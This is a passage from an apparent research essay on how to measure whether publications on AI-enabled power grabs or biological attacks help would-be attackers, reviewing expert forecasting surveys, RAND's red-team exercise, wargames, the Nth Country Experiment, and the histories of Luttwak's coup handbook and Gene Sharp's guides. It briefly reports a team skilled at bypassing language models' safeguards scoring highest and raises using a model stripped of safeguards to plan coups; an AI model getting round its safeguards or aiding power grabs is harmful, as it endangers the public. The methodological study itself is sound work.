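In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute studied the danger from language models by asking 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the baseline probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. Participants then estimated how that probability would change under 13 hypothetical AI capabilities and with various safeguards.

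The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a median expert baseline of 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if an AI system could match the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. It was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, but fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to evade and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

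An author deciding whether to publish needs the same kind of figures: the risk without the publication, the risk with it, and the risk with it after defenders have responded. In the influenza scenario, the defences cancel about nine-tenths of the increase in risk.

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% isn't purely the effect of the capability. An AI system that could match top virologists would probably be better at many other things too, and experts may have allowed for those. A question about a publication has the same problem unless it includes something like the coin toss. The two figures are also medians of answers to separate questions, so a typical expert may not have had a fivefold rise in mind. It is better to calculate each expert's ratio and then take the median. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2026, when it asked how much of the risk of a global catastrophe comes from AI.

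Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. When the Institute checked with SecureBio, it found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so in April 2025. By the experts' own answers, the 2028 risk should therefore have been closer to 1.5% than 0.3%.

A later panel does not seem to have reasoned that way. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the Institute, after the threshold had been crossed. The panel's median estimate of the probability of a similar disaster in 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because the panels were different and the second question also counted outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. But it suggests that the first panel overestimated how much the capability would matter, or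 that the second had not taken its arrival into account. Experts who say that a publication would greatly increase the risk might likewise leave their estimates unchanged after it came out.

### Predicting a trial

The panel also predicted the outcome of Hong's laboratory trial before it was known, which gave Parry's team a rare chance to check expert judgement against a measured result. The panel as a whole overestimated the novices, but its groups differed a good deal.

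| | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success, with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, even though they knew the work best. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. There were only 17 virologists, so the gap between the groups could partly be chance, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from one trial. Still, the median forecast in every group was too high, so the errors did not cancel out.

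Parry and colleagues note that AI systems have improved on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected. People seem to have underestimated how well models would do on tests and overestimated how much they would help a novice. These errors push an estimate of uplift in opposite directions, so no simple correction would fix the estimate.

After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small change is defensible, because a trial of laboratory skill covers only one of many steps towards an outbreak.

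The team also asked respondents what they would conclude if a future trial found that language models made novices five times as likely to succeed. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. No trial can show how much a gain in skill raises the risk of disaster, so this is a good question for experts. Before testing how well ordinary readers understand a governance analysis, an assessor could similarly ask experts how much each possible result would change their estimate. If no result would change it, there is little reason to run the test for their benefit.

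### Surveys about power

Recent surveys have asked about broader dangers of the same kind. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. The experts gave "power centralization" an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were, and 11% if they took practical and affordable precautions.

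Both figures measure something broader than the probability of a power grab. The category covers any concentration of power and resources that AI causes, including an unfair distribution of its benefits. A catastrophe could be the worldwide collapse of democracy or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. An expert worried only about monopolies could therefore have given a high estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute came closer in its 2026 survey by asking experts about democracy itself. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. But an elected leader can dismantle a democracy without advanced AI, and a power grab in only one country would not count.

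These numbers can't serve as a base rate for AI-enabled power grabs. They show that people will answer questions about AI's political effects, and that the answers depend heavily on what happens to the technology and whether anyone takes precautions.

### How many experts would it take?

Suppose, for illustration, that a publication raises the risk of a power grab by 10%. Each expert estimates the risk twice, once with the publication and once without it, and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 1.65. If the true risk is 2%, about two-thirds of the estimates will lie between 1.2% and 3.3%.

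Because the errors multiply, the calculation uses logarithms. A typical error of 1.65 becomes ln 1.65 ≈ 0.5, and a 10% rise becomes ln 1.1 ≈ 0.0953. For the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect, the number of experts is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5² / 0.0953² ≈ 430

The calculation includes a 2 because both answers contain an error. Only a few dozen people work on the subject, and a survey of thirty experts could reliably detect a rise only if it were about 44% or larger.

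The calculation assumes that all the errors are independent, which is too pessimistic in one respect. An expert who overestimates the risk without the publication will probably also overestimate the risk with it, and much of that error cancels out when the organisers compare the two answers. If the errors in each expert's two answers had a correlation of 0.9, about 43 experts would be enough. This is a good reason to ask the same people both questions.

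A typical error of 1.65 is optimistic. In Parry's first survey, the middle half of forecasts of the outbreak risk ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. If that spread roughly matches the size of the errors, and the errors are independent, detecting a 10% rise would take about 27,000 experts.

Adding more experts would not remove an error that they all share, and it would make the wrong answer look more certain. For example, a publication might raise the risk by 10%, multiplying it by 1.1. If every expert overestimates this multiplier by a factor of 1.2, their average will settle at 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32, a 32% rise. If every expert underestimates it by the same factor, the average will settle at about 0.92, and the harmful publication will appear to reduce the risk by about 8%.

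### Do experts share a bias?

People who study AI-enabled power grabs read many of the same reports and talk to each other, so they could easily share a bias. People who choose this work are also likely to think the danger is large. Saeri and colleagues make a similar point about their own panel, whose members volunteered and rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise.

Political scientists have argued about this problem in measuring democracy. Little and Meng (2024) suggested that experts who are gloomy about democracy around the world mark down the countries they assess. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested the idea on 334 experts who rate countries for the Varieties of Democracy project, 88% of whom said that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. The researchers asked a random half about the world first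 and the other half about their own country first. On a scale from 0 for a large decline to 1 for a large improvement, those asked about the world first gave their country an average of 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

The survey also asked whether restaurants in the expert's country had improved. The order did affect these answers, which averaged 0.63 among experts who had first considered the state of democracy worldwide and 0.71 among the others. Marquardt and colleagues interpret the two results together as suggesting that experts can stop their view of one thing from influencing their judgement of another, at least within their own field.

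This result is reassuring about democracy experts rating democracy, but less so about a question that is partly outside everyone's field. A specialist on armies judging what AI systems could do may be in much the same position as the democracy experts were with restaurants. The experiment also tested only one source of bias, the influence of one question on the next. Organisers can deal with that by randomising the order of the questions, but this won't remove bias that experts share from years of reading the same literature.

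### Choosing the panel

It isn't obvious who counts as an expert on seizing power with AI. Scholars of coups know how plots succeed, engineers know what AI systems can do, and officers know which orders soldiers would refuse. In the 2025 study of biological risk, 59% of the experts worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, but people who know both armies and advanced AI are likely to be much rarer.

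The best approach is to recruit several groups of experts, let them read each other's reasons, and report each group's answers separately. If the coup scholars think a publication is harmless and the engineers don't, a single median would hide that disagreement, which is the most useful finding. The virologists' results are also a reason to include superforecasters, who may know less about the subject but are used to putting numbers on uncertain events.

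A panel would probably include some of the people who wrote the publications. They have thought hardest about the question, but they also have an obvious reason to believe that their work does good. Many of the panellists in the study by Saeri and colleagues are also its co-authors, although a small core team designed the study and analysed anonymous answers. The conflict of interest is greater when panellists judge a report they wrote. It seems sensible to let them explain their reasoning to the others, then calculate the result with and without their numbers.

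Nobody can check the panel's main answer, because there are no known AI-enabled power grabs to compare it with. Organisers can still score people on related questions that resolve within a year or so, such as whether a company will adopt a particular safeguard. Parry's team did something similar when it ranked forecasters on 12 questions about the laboratory trial. The 15 most accurate had given a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all the forecasters. Their accuracy on the trial justifies trusting their outbreak estimates a little more, but it doesn't prove that they can predict outbreaks.

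### Asking without spreading the answer

The organisers have to show experts a passage to ask whether it would help a usurper. With a panel of 430, many people would see material that the authors are considering withholding. The best-informed candidates for the panel may also work closely with the people Forethought considers most likely to attempt a power grab.

The 2022 tournament faced a milder version of this problem. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the organisers kept one question out of the main event because they worried about spreading dangerous information, and instead asked about engineered and natural pathogens in a separate survey at the start and end. Such a survey is safer than weeks of group discussion, in which people might work out the dangerous details together, but participants learn less from each other.

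For a governance analysis, the organisers could show the full text to half a dozen people they trust and give everyone else a general description, such as "a passage that explains which of a country's institutions is easiest to bypass". Each member of the larger panel would then judge the passage they imagined. Saeri and colleagues had this problem when they asked experts about "pragmatic mitigations". They deliberately kept the description short and acknowledge that different experts may have pictured different policies.

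### Finding out where people disagree

An expert elicitation is unlikely to establish whether a publication raises the risk by 10%, because there are so few suitable experts and no way to check their estimates. It is better at finding the assumption on which people disagree.

Suppose that two experts judge the publication in the twenty-actor example. One says that it would lower the risk by 9%, and the other that it would raise it by 15%. When the organisers ask for the parts of each estimate, both experts say that the publication would raise the chance of an attempt by a tenth and the attacker's chance of success by a tenth. The first expects defenders to respond by cutting the chance of success by 25%, while the second expects a cut of only 5%, so their estimates differ only because they disagree about how much defenders would achieve.

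Forecasters' written reasons can show where they disagree even when nobody has divided the question into parts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey about restrictions on AI releases, some forecasters expected governments to act soon, and took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others expected governments to act later because they thought voluntary restraint by companies would replace regulation. Evidence about how governments respond when companies restrain themselves might have settled this disagreement, but more evidence that companies were withholding models would not have.

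Discussion can also hide a disagreement. In Parry's second survey, the forecasts of outbreak risk were much closer together, but by then the forecasters had seen the trial's results and each other's answers. They may have learned something, or some may have just moved towards the group. Organisers should therefore keep the first-round answers and ask people why they changed their minds.

The two experts in the example could stop arguing about usurpers and look at how often governments and companies have acted on similar reports, and how long they took, which is much easier to find out.

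## How far can red-team exercises and wargames help?

Researchers can have people play the plotter and see how well they do, instead of asking experts whether a publication would help one. In a red-team exercise, people take the adversary's side to find out what it could achieve. A wargame adds opponents who respond and umpires who decide what happens next. The players can be retired officers or engineers, so researchers don't have to recruit the leaders who would refuse to join a trial.

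### Planning against a fictional country

In the version closest to a randomised trial, the organisers invent a country, describe its constitution, armed forces and AI companies, and ask teams to plan a seizure of power there. All teams can use any other published material, but only a randomly chosen half receive the publication being tested. Judges then score the plans without knowing which teams had it. The difference between the two groups' average scores is an estimate of how much the publication helps with planning.

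The other half should get an unrelated text of the same length, so that all the teams spend the same time reading. Both halves should have an AI assistant, because anyone plotting in 2026 could use one. The publication's uplift is what it adds to the assistant's help, and the organisers would have to stop the assistant from looking the publication up.

In a wargame set in an invented country, a publication will look useful if the organisers build in the weakness it describes and worthless if they leave it out. It would be safer to ask several people who haven't read the publication to invent a country each.

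### RAND's exercise on biological attacks

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) used much the same structure to test language models. Twelve teams of three researchers played groups such as a doomsday cult or a private military company in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each person could work up to 80 hours.

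Eight judges, four specialists in biology and four in security, scored each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9. Teams with a language model averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52. The difference of 0.22 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and the judges rated none of the twelve plans satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues describe no attempt to hide from the judges which teams had a model. A test of a publication would need to hide from the judges which teams had read it.

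With so few teams, one unusual team can distort the result. In one scenario, the team without a model spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise. The two teams with models beat it by an average of 0.81 points, but the gap may only reflect that team's poor performance rather than uplift from the models.

RAND added three more teams to see how much the players' backgrounds mattered. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they came last and third from last among the fifteen teams. The third was skilled at bypassing the models' safeguards but had no background in biology or operations. It got the highest score, 5.24, but only four judges scored its plan, and they did so without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

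Mouton and colleagues attribute that team's success in biology mainly to careful reading of published research rather than to the model. This is the study's most interesting result for anyone worried about publications. But it comes from one team, which chose its own reading, so it can't show how much the reading added.

The main result is out of date because it applies to the models of summer 2023. One of the two models refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the internet. By 2025, Anthropic had found a large improvement in written plans in a small trial with Claude Opus 4, though Hong's trial did not show a similar benefit in the laboratory.

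### What a dozen teams can detect

In RAND's exercise, the gap between the groups had to be about one point to be statistically significant. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they would need ten times as many teams to detect a gap of 0.22 points. That estimate looks too low. Their test statistic was 0.49 and would have to be about four times as large, 1.96, to reach significance. The statistic grows with the square root of the number of teams, so they would need about sixteen times as many teams.

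For a trial with *n* teams in each group, the smallest difference that it has an 80% chance of detecting is

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

The difference *d* is measured in standard deviations, which show how much scores usually vary from team to team. With 12 teams in each group, *d* is 2.8 × 0.408, or about 1.1 standard deviations. If a publication helped that much, the average team that had it would outscore about 87% of the teams that didn't. In RAND's exercise, the standard deviation within each group was roughly 0.9 points, so a difference of that size would be about one point on the nine-point scale.

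| Difference to detect, in standard deviations | Teams in each group | People, at three per team | Hours of work, at 80 per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 | 12 | 72 | about 5,800 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 378 | about 30,000 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 2,352 | about 188,000 |

If a governance analysis improved teams' plans by half a standard deviation, its authors would be worried, but a trial with 12 teams in each group would detect an improvement of that size less than a quarter of the time.

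Much of the variation in scores arises because some teams plan better than others. The organisers could allow for this by having every team write a plan first, then giving half of them the publication and letting all of them revise. If the first and final scores had a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first score would reduce the number of teams needed in each group from 63 to about 23. But a team already committed to one plan may ignore an idea it would have used at the start.

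### The Nth Country Experiment

One team can be enough to test whether something can be done at all. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California asked young physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified literature. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published declassified records of the project, two physicists with recent doctorates began the work, and a third joined in 1965 before one of the original pair left. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions.

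The laboratory expected the project to last a year, but it took about three. One of the designers later recalled that after their final briefing at Livermore, James Frank, a weapons designer there, told them their weapon would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Outsiders can't check that claim. The Nuclear Museum notes that some experts had doubts, and that the critique in the original report is so heavily redacted that its objections are unclear.

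The experiment tested whether the public literature was enough for a few very able people. It had no comparison group working without a particular book or article, so the result can't show how much any one source helped.

The three physicists also knew that a bomb could be built, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos did not. Bostrom calls this kind of help an idea hazard, and by 1964 no experiment could have included a comparison group without that knowledge. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have produced the design, since the laboratory had chosen these from the top quarter of American physics PhDs. A country with a design would still need the nuclear material to build a weapon.

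A similar exercise could test how easily others would reach the main argument of an unpublished governance analysis. The organisers would give teams everything public and count how many arrived at the argument. This would estimate what Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession without showing the teams the draft. If nine out of twelve teams found the argument within a few weeks, a determined plotter probably would too, so publishing would give that plotter little. If none of them found it, up to about a quarter of similar teams might still be able to, but the authors would have a reason to be careful about publishing.

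The result of a red-team exercise would apply only to people already determined to seize power, because asking a team to look for ways to do it gives the team an idea that an opportunist may never have had.

### Exercises on political power

In the United States, organisers have used wargames to study threats to democracy, though not to measure the effect of a text. Rosa Brooks, a former Defense Department official, and Nils Gilman, a historian, launched the Transition Integrity Project in late 2019 to prepare for a disputed presidential election. The project's *Preventing a Disrupted Presidential Election and Transition* (2020) describes four exercises from June 2020 with 67 players, including former officials, campaigners and journalists from both main parties.

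Seven teams took the roles of the two campaigns, each party's elected officials, federal employees, the media and the public. They played a matrix game, in which a team proposes an action and argues that it would work, and the other teams can argue that it wouldn't. Umpires weigh the arguments, and a dice roll helps decide whether the action succeeds.

Each of the four exercises started from a different election result. Two ended with Joe Biden taking office, and two reached Inauguration Day with both sides still claiming the presidency. The Transition Integrity Project concluded that a determined candidate could contest the result into January and that a sitting president had a large advantage. It also warned that federal law gave Congress little guidance for settling disputes at its joint session on 6 January 2021.

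The attack on the Capitol took place that day, five months after the report came out. The warning was good, but the gaps in the law had been evident since the 2000 election, so the players did not discover them.

The organisers acknowledged that they had not modelled legal strategy in any detail and had too few people to represent the states or grassroots movements. The team playing the military refused to back the president, but some participants wondered whether the players were just repeating what they had seen the real military do that month.

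Brooks, Gilman and the journalist Barton Gellman ran the Democracy Futures Project in May and June 2024. The Brennan Center, a think tank, hosted its five exercises, which imagined a second Trump presidency. Current or former Republicans played the president, using promises Trump had made publicly. Nearly 200 people took part, according to The New Republic's *I Helped Run “War Games” on Trump’s Plans. They Were Not Reassuring*. One of the organisers reports in *How to harden our defenses* (2024) that the president's side overwhelmed its opponents in two of the five games, and that serious bloodshed was largely avoided only because of lucky dice rolls.

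The president's side won two of the five games, which gives very little idea of how often it would win. Even if all five games had repeated the same situation, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. A later event that matched one of the games wouldn't prove much either, because the players were working from published promises.

### When people take an exercise for a plot

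In September 2020 the conservative writer Michael Anton published "The Coming Coup?", which used the Transition Integrity Project's report as evidence of what Democrats were planning. He repeated the charge in The American Mind's *From death threats to lies*, claiming that the report promised a "street fight" if Biden lost. The report recommends that people preparing for a contested election consider that it "may well be a street fight, not a legal battle". That recommendation does not mention a Biden defeat, and the report calls for peaceful protest.

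The critics could cite more from the third exercise, in which Biden won the popular vote but lost the Electoral College. The team playing his campaign withdrew its concession and tried to overturn the result. The organisers reported these moves without recommending them, but a reader who already suspected a plot could easily take them as a plan. Judicial Watch's *The Militant Left’s Plan to Disrupt the 2020 Presidential Election* (2020) put that interpretation in its title.

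The organisers had written in the report itself that they wanted to prompt people to act and had no role in advising either campaign. In The American Interest's *Getting from November to January* (2020), one of them argued that people could still prevent the worst outcomes if they started planning. Brooks made a similar case in the Washington Post, writing that identifying the most serious risks might be the best way to avert a disaster (extract posted by Election Law Blog as *Rosa Brooks WaPo opinion piece*). Forethought gives much the same reason for publishing its work on coups. It is a good reason, but it won't reassure someone who doubts the organisers' honesty.

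The Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, also drew suspicion for its own wargame of the 2020 election. The Bulwark's *Notes on an Authoritarian Conspiracy* treated the result as evidence of the institute's ambitions.

In 2024 a researcher at the Heritage Foundation and two colleagues launched a new project under the Transition Integrity Project's name and invited about 50 people to two online exercises. Several of their findings repeat the 2020 report almost word for word, except that Biden is now the president who might misuse his office. Both projects described their exercises as bipartisan, though the 2024 organisers deny that the 2020 project was. Both concluded that a sitting president could use the executive branch to contest an election, which may be a real feature of the office. They disagreed about which president to fear, probably because of who organised the exercises.

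An exercise about AI-enabled power grabs could provoke the same reaction, with more serious consequences. If one faction takes another's wargame for a rehearsal, it may start preparing too, which could start the scramble that 80,000 Hours warns about. The write-up of the exercise is also a publication with its own uplift.

The organisers could publish the design and the scores but keep the plans private. Mouton and colleagues did this, though they printed some edited extracts from the teams' conversations with the models. The US Department of Energy still withholds the Nth Country Experiment's list of sources nearly sixty years after the work ended. It is harder to keep the plans from a political exercise secret, because critics would ask what the players had done and a refusal to answer would look suspicious.

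### What players and umpires get wrong

Wargame players may take risks that a real plotter would not, because they won't be imprisoned or shot if their coup fails. The Transition Integrity Project designed its scenarios to encourage both campaigns to take aggressive but plausible actions, and its organisers later wondered whether the game had rewarded partisan behaviour. An exercise like this can't estimate *a*, the chance that someone attempts a power grab, because the organisers ask the players to compete for power.

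Players also have motives of their own. The Livermore physicists chose the harder of two known types of weapon, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers pointed out that a government trying to get a weapon might care more about speed. Retired officials planning a fictional coup might also prefer a clever plan to a dull one that was more likely to work.

The umpires' beliefs can affect a wargame's result more than anything the players do. Suppose a plan needs three actions to succeed in turn. The plan succeeds about 22% of the time if the umpires give each action a 60% chance, but only about 6% of the time if they give each one 40%. There is no record of AI-enabled power grabs against which to check either estimate. This problem is worst when umpires must judge how much of a plotter's human support an AI system could replace, which is the most important question.

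Hiding which teams had the publication stops judges from deliberately favouring those teams. But judges who have read the publication and believe it may still give high marks to any plan that follows its argument, whether or not the argument is correct. The organisers could partly address this by using some judges who have read the publication and some who haven't, then comparing their scores.

Wargames have an advantage over a trial of individual leaders because defenders can play too. The organisers could run some games where both sides have read the publication and others where neither has. Comparing the results would estimate the publication's net effect on the attackers' chance of success, at least within the game. The estimate would still miss real delays, because a player can make army reforms in an afternoon that might take a legislature twenty years.

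Measuring uplift with wargames would also take many games. In the twenty-actor example, an attempt succeeds 20% of the time without the publication and 16.5% of the time once defenders have responded to it. Detecting that difference from wins and losses would take about 1,900 games without the publication and another 1,900 with it.

### Could AI systems play the readers?

Nobody could recruit enough people for 3,800 games, but language models could play every side in all of them. It would still be unclear whether the models respond to a text as people do, which is a harder problem than finding enough players.

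Suppose a publication improves plans by half a standard deviation when people write them, but by only a tenth when a model does, because the model could already produce most of the argument without it. Thousands of games played by the model would give a very precise estimate of a tenth. That estimate would be right for the model but badly wrong for the leaders the authors are worried about. Runs of one model also share the same tendencies, so a thousand of them are closer to one player repeating the game than to a thousand different players.

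Keeping the text from the comparison group is difficult too. "AI-Enabled Coups" has been online since April 2025, and it, or discussions of it, may well be in models' training data. A model that has learned the argument can't play a leader who has never come across it. Testing a draft before publication would avoid this, unless its main points were already online.

Some models would refuse to take part. A model that strictly followed the rules Forethought recommends might not plan a coup even in a fictional country. The organisers could ask a developer for a version without those safeguards, but they would then have a system that helps people plan power grabs, along with thousands of plans. That seems a large risk to take for an estimate of uncertain value.

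To find out whether AI players can stand in for people, researchers would have to run the same exercise with both, give the publication to half of the human teams and half of the AI teams, and compare its effect on each. Comparing only their usual choices would not be enough, because a model could choose the same actions as human players, equally often, and still respond differently to a new text. The test therefore requires a good measurement of the publication's effect on people, which the AI players were supposed to replace. With 12 human teams in each group, the estimated effect on people would have a margin of error of about 0.8 standard deviations, so the comparison would reveal only a large mismatch.

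AI players could still help organisers decide what to test with people. The AI players could replay one scenario hundreds of times while the organisers varied a single assumption, such as how quickly a court responds or how many soldiers an AI system can replace. If the outcome hardly changed, the organisers would have some reason to use their few human teams to test an assumption that mattered more.

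## What happened after earlier writings on how to seize power?

Players in an exercise know that nothing real depends on the result. A few real plotters and protesters had access to published texts on taking power or removing rulers, and people still argue about whether the texts helped them. The best-known examples are a handbook on coups, a scholar's guides to bringing down dictators without violence, and law journal articles about a badly written American statute.

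A text contributed to someone's success only if he had it, he used it, it changed his plan, and the change affected the outcome. Evidence of the first two is fairly easy to find, and people often treat it as proof of the other two.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that a plotter owned a particular book, a 50% chance that he used it if he owned it, a 30% chance that using it changed his plan, and a 10% chance that the change decided the outcome. The chance that the book made the difference is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.3%. If the police find a copy in his house, the chance rises to 1.5%. If he cites the book in his own plan, so that he certainly used it, the chance is 3%. Most of the doubt is about whether the book changed his plan and whether that change decided the outcome, and searching his house does little to reduce it.

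The same four tests apply to defenders. A government may own a warning and never act on it.

### Luttwak's handbook

Edward Luttwak, a military strategist, published *Coup d'état*, a handbook on coups, in 1968. It has gone through seven editions in English and nineteen in other languages. In the preface to the 2016 Harvard edition, Luttwak says he wanted to explore the politics of newly independent states and never meant to supply a real do-it-yourself manual. He adds that people have occasionally told him the book guided one coup or another.

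The earliest case for which Luttwak claims firm evidence is in Morocco. On 16 August 1972, four fighter jets attacked King Hassan II's airliner as he flew home from France. The king survived. General Mohammed Oufkir, the defence minister, died of gunshot wounds that day. Luttwak writes that a search of Oufkir's study turned up a heavily annotated, bloodstained copy of the French edition on the desk. He does not say who searched the study, how he heard about it or what was in the notes.

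Reports from the time support the rest of the story. Johnson (1972) wrote in *General Oufkir's last interview*, published in The Spectator, that Morocco's interior minister had named Oufkir as the principal plotter. Time's *Et Tu, Oufkir?* describes the attack in detail. These reports are good evidence that the Moroccan government blamed Oufkir, but the story of the book on the desk still depends on Luttwak's account.

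If the copy was there, Oufkir had probably read it. He also had an innocent reason to read a book on how coups work, because he was in charge of the kingdom's security and someone had tried to kill the king a year earlier. He told Johnson that every country has such incidents and that "the essential thing is to have good insurance". He could have made his notes while protecting the king, while plotting against him, or both.

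The book also seems unlikely to have shaped the attack. Luttwak describes a coup as swift and bloodless, and says that coups rarely succeed if the plotters do much shooting, whereas firing on the king's airliner was an assassination attempt. Any plans Oufkir had for after the king's death may have drawn more on the book, but the plot never got that far.

The pilots shot badly. According to Hassan's brother, whose account Time reported, King Hassan radioed them, pretended to be the flight engineer and said that the king was mortally wounded. They escorted the airliner to Rabat, where it landed with two of its three engines out. The coup failed, so the book can't have put Oufkir in power. It might have encouraged him to try, although the previous year's attempt had already shown him that other people were willing to.

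Luttwak also says that the book's use "has been documented" in two successive coups in the Philippines, but he doesn't name the coups or say who documented it. The natural place to check is the official inquiry that followed a coup attempt in December 1989, when about 3,000 soldiers nearly overthrew President Corazon Aquino. The Fact-Finding Commission (1990) produced a 609-page report. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Military Called Divided, Corrupt and Inept*, 198 military and 130 civilian witnesses testified, and soldiers on both sides complained of poor leadership, competing loyalties, unjust promotions and corruption. These grievances help explain why soldiers would join a coup. A mention of Luttwak in the report would confirm that the plotters used his book, but it would not by itself show whether they would have acted differently without it.

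An earlier Philippine plot shows that a plan may have little to do with the outcome. In February 1986, a group of officers prepared to attack President Ferdinand Marcos's palace. PCIJ's *A 25-year rebellion* recounts that their leader tried to recruit a major inside the palace, who reported them. Guards arrested three of the officers, and six hours before the attack was due to begin, Marcos announced on television that he had foiled the plot.

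The remaining plotters took refuge in two military camps. *A Season of Coups* (Nemenzo, 1986) reports that few reinforcements reached them. A unit of 105 men hijacked a commercial plane to get to Manila, where the authorities arrested them on landing. Marcos fell within days anyway, because huge crowds protected the camps and much of the air force and navy changed sides. The plotters had wanted a junta, and Nemenzo argues that the same crowds stopped them from setting one up. An investigator who found a handbook in one of the camps and knew only that Marcos had fallen might have concluded that the handbook had worked.

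### Did governments learn from Luttwak too?

Luttwak reports that security officials from more than one country told him his book had prompted precautions against coups. The most important is to keep several armed forces that answer to different commanders, so that none has a monopoly on force. Another is to spy on one's own officers.

Luttwak does not name the officials he met, and they may have been flattering him. The precautions may also be less effective than he thinks. Miller and colleagues found no fewer coup attempts in countries with divided forces, though dividing them might still make attempts less likely to succeed. Luttwak points out that rival forces are expensive. A government that pays for them has less to spend on winning popularity, which makes unrest more likely.

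South Korea did the opposite of what Luttwak describes. It had three separate military security agencies until 1977, when it merged them at the urging of the United States, which wanted a better-coordinated response to North Korean commandos. Two years later, after an assassin killed the president, the merged agency's commander used it to seize power. Luttwak thinks the commander could not have done so if the agencies had stayed separate. If he is right, the merger was a mistake that nine years of published warnings did not prevent.

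Precautions against coups also protect dictators. Luttwak counts five competing espionage services in Syria under Bashar al-Assad even before the civil war. A text that makes coups harder everywhere helps even the rulers who deserve to lose power, so proof that it helped defenders would not show that it was purely beneficial.

### Gene Sharp's guides to removing dictators

Gene Sharp, a former Harvard researcher, wrote about how unarmed people could bring down a dictatorship through organised protest and non-cooperation. His aim was the opposite of an illegitimate seizure of power, but measuring his influence poses much the same problem. Many of his readers were protesters, and Miller and colleagues argued that protesters have more to learn than generals. If any text about taking power from a government gave its readers a lot of uplift, Sharp's is a good candidate.

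People clearly had Sharp's work, and there is good evidence that they used it. A New York Times article quoted by Global Voices counted 24 languages in which anyone could download his best-known guide, the 93-page *From Dictatorship to Democracy*. RFE/RL reported that Canvas, a Serbian organisation, used Sharp's works to train dissidents in Egypt and elsewhere. Veterans of Otpor, the youth movement that helped overthrow Slobodan Milošević, had founded Canvas. The New York Times also cited an American diplomatic cable reporting that Syrian dissidents had trained by reading Sharp (the article is reproduced in Siasat's *Shy U.S. Intellectual Created Playbook Used in a Revolution*).

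*Change Agent*, an essay by Sharp's critic Marcie Smith, goes much further, claiming that nearly every major American protest movement of the past forty years has used his ideas. According to Waging Nonviolence's *The collapse of communism in Eastern Europe and Gene Sharp’s misunderstood legacy* (2020), Smith also treats those ideas as fundamental to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. The article's writer, who had studied Sharp's relationship to the Arab uprisings of 2011 for a doctorate, thinks that Western media exaggerated his influence on them. Two Egyptian Twitter users responded to the New York Times article by mocking the idea that Sharp had inspired their revolution.

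Almost everyone who discusses Sharp's influence has some reason to get it wrong. His admirers want him to have credit, and critics such as Smith have little to criticise unless he was influential. Governments facing protests would rather blame a foreigner than their own record. In 2008 Iran broadcast an animated video that portrayed Sharp as a CIA agent in charge of infiltrating other countries, a claim his fellow scholars considered ludicrous. Egyptians who had risked their lives had good reason to resent the suggestion that an American had shown them how. These biases don't cancel out neatly, so averaging the claims would be a mistake.

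It is also hard to judge the effect of Sharp's guides from outcomes. The NUS Middle East Institute's *Nonviolence, Violence, and the Middle East Uprisings* examines how well his theory explains Libya, Yemen and Syria, where protest turned to violence. Dissidents in both Egypt and Syria had his guides, but Egypt's president fell after a few weeks, while Syria went to war. The difference must have come mainly from something else, such as how each country's army behaved. The guides may still have had some effect. Without them, Egyptian protesters might have been less disciplined, and Syrian protest might have turned violent sooner. These two cases can't settle the question, because nobody knows how either uprising would have gone if its organisers had never heard of Sharp.

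The Iranian video at least shows that one government that Sharp's readers might oppose knew about him. Police can study a guide to protest as easily as protesters can. It is harder to find out whether the police changed their methods because of the guide, since they rarely explain where their tactics come from.

### The gaps in the Electoral Count Act

The articles on the Electoral Count Act are the most similar to the Forethought report, because scholars wrote them to warn about an institutional weakness. The Constitution says that the vice president opens the states' certificates of electoral votes and that "the votes shall then be counted", but not who counts them or who settles a dispute. Law professors Bruce Ackerman and David Fontana pointed this out in a 2004 article, which the Claremont Review of Books quotes.

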